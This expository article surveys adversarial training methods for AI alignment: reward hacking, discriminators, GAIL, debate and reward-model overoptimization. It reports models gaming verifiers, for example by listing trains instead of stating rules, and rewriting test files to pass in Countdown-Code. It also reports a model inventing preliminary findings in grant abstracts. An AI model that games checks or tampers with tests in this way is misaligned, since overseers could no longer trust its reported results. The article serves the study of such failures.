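# Adversarial Training as a Source of AI Alignment Methods: Critics, Discriminators and Debate

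## Generators, critics and judges

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods that set one learning system against another, so that each improves by exploiting the other's mistakes. In AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, researchers use it to train a *generator*, which produces answers or code, against a *critic*, which evaluates or attacks them. Often a *judge*, a person or another model, decides which of the two has won.

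Adversarial methods are meant to address a weakness in ordinary training, where developers score a model's answers with an evaluator and train the model to score higher. The evaluator makes mistakes, and training leads the model to exploit them, because a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts scores as well as a right one and is often easier to produce.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found models doing this on puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to state a rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checking program checked only whether the output labelled each train correctly. Models from the GPT-5 family, and the open model Olmo 3, sometimes listed the trains one by one instead of stating a rule. GPT-5-mini took more of these shortcuts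 as its reasoning effort increased, with 0 at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

Those models date from 2025, but the same researchers also ran a training experiment that points to the cause. They trained two copies of one base model, changing only the checker. One checker renamed the trains before testing the output, so that a real rule still passed but a list of names failed. The copy trained with this checker hardly cheated. The other copy began listing names partway through training and did so more and more. Raising an evaluator's score without improving the quality it is meant to measure is called *gaming* the evaluator. When the score is also the training reward, this is usually called *reward hacking*.

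### Rewards and where they come from

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches a heater on and off at random. It receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and over many attempts it learns to heat the room when it is cold. For a language model, the action is a whole answer to a prompt, which usually receives a single reward.

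In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer. Its score serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward by comparing the final number in a solution with the known answer, or by running the submitted code against a set of tests. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term RLVR, recalls that the team first meant to call it RL with Ground Truth rewards, ground truth being the correct answer. The change was wise because a program can pass or fail a set of tests without anyone knowing whether it is correct.

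The *KL penalty* is a charge for drifting from the starting model. Training with it maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the price of drift. The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) takes answers that the new model gives and averages the logarithm of how much likelier the new model makes them than the old one did. An answer that has become ten times likelier contributes about 2.3. The charge keeps the model close to the kind of answer on which the evaluator is still reliable. Most RLHF uses it as of 2026, according to Lambert, but many long RLVR runs have dropped it, partly because a checking program seemed harder to over-optimize than a learned reward model. The train puzzles are a reason not to lean on that too heavily.

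*Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. It is a low-compute substitute for training, since both favor high-scoring answers and expose the evaluator's mistakes. If one answer in a hundred triggers a flaw in the evaluator and gets the top score, a batch of a hundred contains at least one such answer 63 percent of the time.

If an imperfect evaluator never changes, reward can rise while accuracy falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The average reward is then the share of answers accepted, whether right or wrong. Suppose that share rises from 50 to 70 percent, while wrong answers grow from a tenth of the accepted ones to a half. Reward has risen by 20 percentage points, but correct answers have fallen from 45 to 35 percent of the total.

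Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect this from the training record alone. If the checker returns the same verdicts whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, training runs the same way and leaves the same logs in both cases, so a monitor with access only to the logs cannot tell them apart. A KL penalty does not help, because it depends only on the model and the checker. In their experiments, outside information in the form of auditors' labels for some of the accepted answers was enough to reduce errors and increase correct answers. An opponent that searches for wrong answers could be another source of such information, but only if something other than the original checker determines whether the opponent is right.

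### A fixed grader and one that adapts

In a two-player *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses. In a made-up example, a generator has to write a program with two parts, A and B, and a grader has time to test only one part. An honest attempt at both parts succeeds three times in five, and either test detects a failed attempt. The generator can instead fake one part and put all its effort into the other, which then works. The table gives the generator's average reward, and the grader's is the negative of that number.

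| Generator's choice | Grader always tests A | Grader always tests B | Grader tests one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write both parts honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake part A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fake part B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The generator scores 1 every time by faking B if the grader always tests A. If the grader chooses the test at random, faking scores 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for honest work.

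*Minimax* play means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The grader's worst case is 1 if it always tests the same part and 0.6 if it tests at random, so it should test at random. Honest work and random testing form an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

A good grader limits how much the generator can score by cheating, but honest work is the better strategy only if it scores above that limit. If honest work succeeds only two times in five, it scores 0.4 on average. The generator then does best by faking A or B at random, and the grader cannot hold its average score below 0.5.

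In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied such a comparison in actual training runs with a fixed grader. In one task, they asked models whether a Python function was correct. A verdict of BUGGY had to include an input on which the function fails, and it earned a reward *r* if the function did fail on that input. A verdict of CORRECT earned *b* without being checked, because tests cannot prove that a function is correct. On a buggy function, CORRECT is therefore a bluff that always earns *b*, while the honest verdict earns *r* only with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding a failing input. For one code model, *p* was 0.735 before training, so equal rewards would favor the bluff.

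The rule that models stay honest when *pr* exceeds *b* held up well, and no run that met this condition ended in wholesale bluffing. But rewarding honesty too heavily caused errors. When *pr* was twice *b*, the two code models still recognized correct programs about as often as before, but at three times *b* they called roughly half of them buggy. A fixed grader can therefore work if somebody sets the rewards well for the particular model, but *p* changes as the model learns.

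An adapting grader raises a different problem, because training may never reach the equilibrium. If each side just answers the other's latest move, the grader tests A, the generator fakes B, the grader switches to B, the generator fakes A, and the generator never does honest work. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, list such oscillation among the common pathologies of training two models with separate objectives. In the table, the solution is a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over moves, which a neural network can play by sampling its outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a game in which a generator corrupts a correct step of reasoning, a reward model has to detect the error, and each plays a mixed strategy.

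The same logic applies to RLHF as a whole. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) formulates RLHF as a minimax problem that aims for a reward model robust to the model that will train on it. One player fits the reward model to all the human data collected so far, while the other trains a model to maximize the current reward, which amounts to searching for the biggest exploit.

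*Self-play* trains one model, or copies of it, in both roles. It is best known from Go, where AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, with the rules of the game deciding who won. Its appeal is that the model always faces an opponent about as strong as itself. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) applies self-play to safety by training a single model to write harmful requests and respond to them. A separate judge model scores each response from 1 (a refusal or a safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and the attack and defense rewards are complementary. Otherwise, the two roles could drift into exchanges that reward both.

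### Three things called a critic

"Critic" has three meanings in this field, and one of them does not refer to an opponent. In actor-critic methods, an old branch of reinforcement learning, the actor is the model that acts, and the critic is a *value network* that predicts how much reward the actor will receive. If the value network predicts 0.6 and the answer receives 1, training uses the difference of 0.4 to make that answer more likely. The value network is trained to reduce its prediction error, and it is not rewarded when the actor does badly. Some algorithms do not use a value network. GRPO, for example, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward in place of the prediction.

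A *discriminator* learns to tell the generator's outputs from examples made by people or by an expert. The two are opponents by construction, because the generator does better when the discriminator fails to identify its outputs. Some critics write objections, for instance that a function fails on an empty list. Such a critic is an opponent when its reward depends on finding faults in the generator's answers. Unlike a bare score, an objection is a claim that somebody can check.

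People mix up value networks and discriminators because they are used in such similar setups. In both, one network produces something and a second evaluates it. The first learns from the second's signals, and only the second has direct access to outside information (real images for a discriminator, actual rewards for a value network). *Model-based actor-critic* (2020) moves directly from this resemblance to the claim that the actor and critic are playing a game.

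Pfau and Vinyals drew the parallel more carefully, describing an environment in which GANs and actor-critic methods coincide. Chance decides whether the critic sees a real image or the actor's, and the reward is 1 if the image is real, so the actor cannot affect the reward. The critic learns which features go with real images, and the actor adds them to its own images. The reward doesn't rise, so the critic lowers the value it gives those features. The conflict between actor and critic comes entirely from this environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, better actions bring more reward, and predicting that reward accurately helps the actor.

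(A value network can still be gamed. Some methods train the actor directly on the critic's estimates, and an actor can then climb toward an overestimate. But being exploitable is not the same as being an adversary. An ordinary frozen reward model is exploitable and opposes nobody.)

### Checking what people cannot check

If people could reliably tell good answers from bad ones, they could label enough of them to fix most evaluators. This is possible for some tasks. People can demonstrate how to pick up a block, and they can recognize a good robot backflip even if they could not program one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses harder tasks, where an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. *Scalable oversight* refers both to the problem of how a weaker supervisor can correctly supervise a stronger system and to the methods that try to solve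 it.

Adversarial methods began outside AI alignment. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, trained an image generator against a discriminator. Adversarial imitation, in 2016, used a discriminator to compare an agent's behavior with an expert's, and the 2018 debate proposal had two models argue in front of a human judge. In all three, the hope is that the opponent improves along with the model it checks, whereas a fixed test falls behind as the model gets stronger.

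There is some evidence for this. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared Llama models trained with ordinary reward models to ones trained with adversarially trained reward models. The second group drifted less from the starting model, and a language model judge preferred their answers, though a model can game that judge too. However, in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a model and an evaluator that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots instead of removing them. This can happen even with a zero-sum payoff, because the opponent is rewarded for mistakes that the judge recognizes, and the generator loses no reward for a mistake that both the opponent and the judge miss.

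How much an opponent can bring to light depends on what it supplies, and there are five possibilities:

- A score. A discriminator or a reward model returns a number, and the generator trains to raise it. The number comes without reasons that anyone could examine.
- A hard input. An attacker writes prompts that make the generator misbehave, and the generator trains on its failures.
- A written objection. The critic names a specific fault, and a judge or a *validator* (an outside check, such as running a test) confirms or rejects it.
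- A misleading solution. The opponent writes a wrong answer designed to pass, and the model that checks solutions learns from being fooled.
- A counter-argument. Two models argue against each other, and a judge who may be weaker than either picks the winner.

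## Discriminators trained on human examples

Because a discriminator learns from a collection of good examples, nobody has to write down what makes them good. In the generative adversarial network (GAN) that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues designed in 2014, the generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator, D, returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between two steps:

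1. The discriminator receives a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. Training moves its scores toward 1 for the real images and toward 0 for the generated ones.
2. The discriminator stays fixed while the generator produces a new batch, and training adjusts the generator so that its images score higher.

The two steps pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E_human[log D(x)] + E_model[log(1 − D(x))]

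Here E_human is an average over the real examples, and E_model is an average over the generator's outputs. The first term is highest when real examples score near 1, and the second is highest when generated examples score near 0. The game between the generator and the discriminator is zero-sum.

The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Take one output, and let h be the probability that a person produces it and m the probability that the model does. That output contributes h log D + m log(1 − D) to the total. The derivative with respect to D is h/D − m/(1 − D), which is zero when

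D* = h / (h + m)

The same formula applies to a single feature of a text if the discriminator uses only that feature. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 2 percent of human texts and 8 percent of the model's. Then D* = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.2, and the model loses reward by using the phrase. If the model reduces its use to 2 percent, the score rises to 0.5, and at half a percent it would be 0.8. A fixed evaluator that favors a phrase rewards it however often it appears, but a well-trained discriminator rewards it only while the model uses it less often than people do.

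When the discriminator is D*, the generator's task amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its distribution and the human one. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. At that point D* is 0.5 for every input, and the generator writes exactly as people do, with the same good and bad habits.

### From images to behavior

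In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon turned the discriminator's score into a reward for behavior. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behavior. GAIL's discriminator takes a situation and an action and estimates the probability, D, that the pair comes from recordings of the expert and not from the agent in training. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), which is about 0.22 when D is 0.2, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. The agent trains on this reward, the discriminator trains on the agent's new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

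Using the discriminator's score as a reward also made adversarial training practical for text. With images, a GAN can pass corrections backward from the discriminator, through each pixel, into the generator. But a text generator picks one word or another, with nothing in between, and corrections cannot pass through that choice. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score of the finished answer.

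The obvious alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the examples word by word. During fine-tuning the model only continues text that the expert wrote, so it never practices continuing after an early mistake of its own. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, describe a further problem with models that reason before answering. Most examples contain only the final answer, so fitting them properly would require adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that might have led to it. A discriminator can score the answer alone, while reinforcement learning finds reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers.

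Early attempts with small language models mostly taught them the form of an answer. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 against a discriminator trained on short answers to reading-comprehension questions. The model learned to give short answers but not to pick the right words from the passage, and its sentences made less sense than before training.

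### Why joint training is unstable

GAN training often fails to settle down, and a very small game shows why. One player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) = xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose that both players keep taking steps of size 0.1 in whatever direction currently helps them:

new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x

If you square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel and x² + y² is multiplied by 1.01. The squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows by 1 percent per step, and after 500 steps the players are about twelve times as far away as when they started. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it, since a step of size s multiplies the squared distance by 1 + s². If the players take turns, the distance stops growing, but they keep circling the equilibrium.

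When the players in the same game start at a distance of 1 from the equilibrium, the average of their first 500 positions is within 0.26 of it, even though they end up twelve units away. This is why players are trained against past opponents as well as the current one. In fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, each player makes its best response to the average of its opponent's past moves. In zero-sum games with finitely many moves, these averages converge to an equilibrium.

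*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this extends to games whose moves are pieces of text. It measures a player's *regret*, the gap between the player's total payoff and what the best single move would have earned over the same rounds. If both players have low average regret in a zero-sum game, their average play is close to an equilibrium. When there are very many moves, players can guarantee this efficiently by adding random noise before choosing the best response to the opponent's history, but not by exact best responses alone. With the noise, regret after T rounds with N possible moves grows in proportion to √(T ln N). For 2^1000 possible texts, ignoring constant factors, about 70,000 rounds would bring the average regret down to a tenth of the largest possible payoff. However, each round requires a true best response, which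 nobody can compute for a language model. Training a model against a fixed opponent only approximates it.

In GANs, the circling often appears as *mode collapse*, where the generator produces only a few kinds of output. An up-to-date discriminator should prevent this. If one kind of picture makes up 2 percent of the real images and all of the generated ones, its D* is about 0.02. But a discriminator that lags behind will still score those pictures highly, and once it catches up, the generator can switch to another kind.

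A discriminator can also be too accurate for the generator to learn from. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so they all score close to 0 and small improvements make no difference. In 2017, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed the *Wasserstein critic*, whose score has no upper or lower limit and can change only gradually between similar inputs. Suppose all the real data sit at 0 on a line and the generator always outputs the number θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to move θ. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks as the generator's output gets closer to the real data.

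Similarity between texts is harder to measure. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Hi there", which is one letter away from "Hit there" but closer in meaning to "Good morning to you". The paper's method, GANPO, therefore applies discriminators to a model's internal representations of a text. GANPO keeps the model in training close to a frozen reference model, much as a KL penalty does, while a separate objective teaches the model people's preferences. The gains were small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers, GANPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 32.3 to 33.9 percent. Jiang and colleagues also note that the trained model may inherit the reference model's flaws.

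Most of the recent language-model methods rely on simpler remedies. One is to skip the discriminator's updates when its accuracy is too high, for instance above 80 percent. Another is a *replay buffer*, a store of the generator's past outputs that the discriminator keeps training on so that old tricks don't work again. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing wildly after around 300 training steps, apparently because the generator was cycling through old tricks that the critic no longer detected. The critic eventually stopped giving useful judgments.

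### A discriminator on top of a test

Code that passes its tests can still be bad code. VARL, a method from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, adds a discriminator to RLVR to take care of what the tests leave out. The reward is a product:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

An answer that passes the check and has a discriminator score (D) of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, while an answer that fails gets zero, however human it looks. The discriminator starts as a copy of the generator's starting model and trains only on outputs that passed the check. Otherwise, it could do well just by detecting failed outputs, which the check already catches.

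The average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average D of the passing outputs, so it matters that a passing output earns D itself rather than some function of D. Many adversarial methods use the log-odds, log(D / (1 − D)), which is −1.39 at D = 0.2. A correct answer with that score would earn less than a failing one, which earns 0, and the model could raise its reward by failing more often. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is never negative, but it has no upper limit, so a few extreme scores can dominate training. D avoids both problems because it stays between 0 and 1.

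Damani and colleagues first tried VARL on fixing bugs in Python programs, using 22,000 human-written fixes. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent, about the same as with RLVR. But the RLVR model tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, while the VARL model's changes were about as small as the human ones. Fine-tuning on the human fixes, or training on the discriminator's score alone, also produced small changes but barely improved accuracy.

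One buggy program contained two mistakes. It lost a list when sorting it, because Python's sort command returns nothing, and it used the wrong symbol for powers. The fine-tuned model corrected the symbol but not the sorting mistake. The RLVR model replaced the program with a different one, which was also wrong. VARL corrected both mistakes and changed nothing else.

The second task was writing stories from prompts posted on Reddit. There is no test for a good story, so a language model checked each story by comparing it with a human one, and a stronger model, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent. RLVR did marginally better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. By the formula for D*, a discriminator that tracked tone alone would score those ominous stories at about 0.17.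 VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human mix of tones and styles. Even the strongest KL penalty that the researchers tried left RLVR's stories further from human writing than VARL's, and it lowered the win rate.

The third experiment is the most relevant to reward hacking. In Countdown-Code, a model has to combine a few given numbers into a target number and write the expression into a program file. It also returns the file that tests the program, so it can cheat by changing the test. Models trained with RLVR learned to cheat almost immediately. Cheating stayed above 96 percent with every KL penalty that the researchers tried, probably because an altered test file shares most of its text with the original, which keeps the penalty small. VARL reduced cheating to 1 percent and raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, nearly as high as RLVR reached with a test that the model could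 not change. During VARL training, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, presumably because it had become common enough for the discriminator to recognize.

Multiplying the two scores mattered here. When the researchers added them instead, a model that cheated still received the full point for passing, and the low discriminator score reduced its total only a little. On bug fixing, whether the scores were multiplied or added made hardly any difference.

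The examples supply outside information that, as Moya and colleagues showed, is missing from a flawed checker's training record. But the examples in Countdown-Code came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10 percent of them contained cheating. In theory, a discriminator trained on them should stop penalizing cheating once the generator's cheating rate falls to 10 percent, and should reward cheating below that rate. The 1 percent result is better than the theory predicts, and it would be unwise to count on it. The generator may have almost stopped producing cheating answers, which would have left training with little cheating to reinforce.

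### Training without a test

On all three tasks, the discriminator's score alone did little to improve performance. Other researchers have had more success with it, mainly by making the critic stronger.

RARO, Cai and colleagues' method, has no automatic check. One language model serves as both generator and critic. The critic sees two answers to the same question, one from an expert and one from the generator, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. In the math experiments, the critic earned a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, while the generator earned 1 when the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The critic therefore earns more on average by declaring a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55 percent.

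The game is therefore not quite zero-sum. A definite verdict gives the two roles 1 point in total and a tie gives them 1.15, so both can settle for a tie. In normal training the critic came to declare ties about 70 percent of the time, and the generator kept improving. When the researchers stopped the critic from reasoning first, it declared a tie every time and learning stalled. The same thing happened in the run without a replay buffer. Still, allowing ties improved the results. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3 percent on a set of math problems with the full method and 38.6 percent when the critic could not declare ties. Removing the replay buffer lowered the score the most, to 35.4 percent.

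*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes RAL, a method that returns to a plain discriminator that evaluates one answer at a time, but allows it to be much larger than the generator. The table shows percent accuracy for both methods, alongside fine-tuning on the same examples and RLVR.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Discriminator only | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
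| Countdown (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Math problems, 7B model (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown-Code (Bou and colleagues) | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

A generator can learn multiplication from a discriminator trained only to tell the generator's answers from example answers. The examples were all correct, and a number leaves little room for style, so once the generator's answers have the right format and length, the main remaining difference is their errors. A discriminator that can do some arithmetic will pick up on this difference, and its scores can be useful without being perfect. In these experiments, the scores tracked how far off an answer was, so a near miss scored higher than a wild guess. RLVR gives both zero.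 If every attempt at a problem fails, RLVR provides no learning signal, which may be why it did worst on the chemistry task, where the generator started out weak.

Larger discriminators and longer training made the difference. On Countdown-Code, the generator reached 72 percent with a discriminator of 1.7 billion parameters and 88 percent with one of 32 billion, after 4,000 steps. Damani and colleagues used a discriminator no bigger than the generator and made a single pass through the data, which probably explains much of why theirs taught so little about correctness. The table's comparison with RLVR slightly favors RAL, which trained for longer, and the leads on multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margin of error. Fine-tuning easily won on the chemistry task, so adversarial training is not always worth the trouble.

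The critic remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues used theirs to judge a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each math problem, and the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 percent.

### Surface features

A discriminator uses whatever most easily separates the two sources, which is often something nobody cares about. When Damani and colleagues let the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generator's stories swung up and down as the two models adapted to each other. Their main experiments avoided this by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

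Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, followed one such shortcut in detail. Their discriminator, part of a method called PARED, uses only eight numbers about an answer, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. Its formula is simple enough that anyone can read off what it rewards. For a small Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned on the examples, it rewarded length. When the researchers trained the model against a frozen copy of this discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the examples averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator nearly always scored the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's own.

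When the researchers kept refitting the discriminator to the model's latest answers, answer length settled near 648 tokens. The model beat the untuned one in 85.8 percent of decided comparisons, against 58.1 percent with the frozen discriminator. However, leaving length out of the eight numbers worked about as well. The model then won 83.7 percent of comparisons when the discriminator was frozen and 84.6 percent when it was refitted. So refitting the discriminator can correct a shortcut that the designers missed, but much of its advantage disappears if they anticipate the shortcut. A single language model judged all of these comparisons, and it may be biased toward certain styles.

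A frozen evaluator can fail even if it is a capable model with good instructions. Bou and colleagues asked a generator for research paper abstracts without specifying a field, though all the examples were biomedical. In one version, the frozen evaluator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told that the real papers were biomedical. It was shown a real and a generated abstract together and had to pick the real one. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a discriminator that kept training, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical, and they covered about as wide a range of topics as before training.

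### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

Several methods that train without an automatic check relied on one earlier, when their examples were prepared. In RARO's Countdown experiment, the expert answers came from GPT-5, and the researchers discarded every problem that GPT-5 failed to solve. RAL's multiplication examples were also all correct. This is a reasonable way to test whether a discriminator can detect correctness, but nobody can filter examples like this in the fields where these methods would be most useful. If 30 percent of an expert's answers contain a certain mistake, the formula for D* does not reward the generator for making it less often than that.

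The examples can also come from a stronger model. GAD, which Ye and colleagues published in 2025, trains a student model against a discriminator that distinguishes the student's answers from a teacher's. It needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose internals are secret. This is a good way to catch up with the teacher, but the discriminator doesn't reward the student for surpassing the teacher.

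A pure discriminator penalizes answers that are better than anything in the examples. If people would almost never write a certain brilliant proof, h is close to zero, so once the model produces that proof regularly, D* is also close to zero and the discriminator classifies the proof as the model's. VARL reduces this penalty, because a brilliant answer that passes the check still gets slightly more reward than a failing one, but it gets less than an ordinary correct answer. The ceiling is not yet the main problem in open-ended writing, where language model judges preferred human stories to VARL's 78 percent of the time and human poems to RARO's best 75 percent of the time.

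Even a small number of good demonstrations can help. With 500 examples, Wiliński and colleagues got a 57.9 percent win rate from fine-tuning alone and 65.5 percent from fine-tuning followed by PARED. But their examples came from GPT-5.1, and no one has yet tried the method on human demonstrations. Scalable oversight concerns tasks that people can neither do nor reliably judge, and for those tasks there may be no suitable examples.

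The last experiment by Bou and colleagues shows that a discriminator can miss made-up findings even when it has excellent examples. They trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, giving it only the title of a real proposal. Biomedical researchers who saw the real and generated abstracts side by side mistook the generated one for the real one 55 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Abstracts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed as real in 21 to 37 percent of comparisons. As training went on, the model's abstracts became more coherent and began to describe preliminary findings, with hypotheses and experiments that followed from them. The model had made up these findings, since it had seen only a title. Real abstracts also describe preliminary findings, and the discriminator had no way to check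 whether any of them were true.

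## Reward models and how they are gamed

In ordinary RLHF, developers train the reward model once on people's preferences, freeze it, and then train the generator against it. Because the reward model is frozen, it can't respond when the generator learns a new way to fool it, whereas a discriminator that keeps training can.

To predict which of two answers people will prefer, the reward model gives each one a score, r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability:

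probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. If everyone prefers A to B, training can keep widening the gap between their scores, whether A is slightly better or much better. The scores are therefore more reliable for ranking answers than for measuring how much better one is than another. A single number also leaves a lot out. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

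A reward model can be right about most answers and still be a bad target, because training searches for the answers that score highest. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and the two have equal variance. The top-scoring answers then tend to be both good and overrated. If an answer scores 4 points above the mean, its true quality is on average only 2 points above the mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats this as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If this were the only problem, true quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score.

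Answer quality can also fall, because the search for high-scoring answers eventually reaches ones unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

### Overoptimization curves

To measure this effect, researchers need to know the true reward, and asking people about every answer would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. Two formulas fit the results:

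best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, whose average reward is set to zero. The initial gain is measured by a, and b measures how strongly the reward model's errors then reduce the true reward. Both a and b depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of samples. The table shows an example with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

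| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled (n) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

True reward peaks at d = 2 and falls back to zero by d = 4, where picking the highest-scoring of 24 million answers is no better on average than taking the first one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

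The reinforcement learning curve bends more slowly. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the two.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger generators gained less from training but did not overoptimize more. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward at any given distance from the starting model, though the researchers thought this result might depend on their training settings.

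Direct preference methods train the generator on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, but they still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for true reward.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much updating the critic helps. If developers divide training into k equal stages, collect new preferences and train a new reward model before each new stage, and a and b stay the same, true reward ends up b·d·log k higher than with a single reward model. In the example with b = 0.5, training to d = 7.4 against one reward model gains nothing. Using two in succession gains 2.6, almost twice the most that one reward model could achieve at any d. Gao and colleagues derived this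 result without testing it, and they expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

They also warned against extrapolating the curves to models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator, which they thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do. Current models are much more capable, so the curves are best read as describing a generator that finds the evaluator's errors by accident.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

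Theoretical work from 2026 clarifies how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training is allowed to use. The reason for log M is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. For 600 comparisons this limit is 3.8 standard deviations, and for 300,000 it is 5.2. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by little more than a third.

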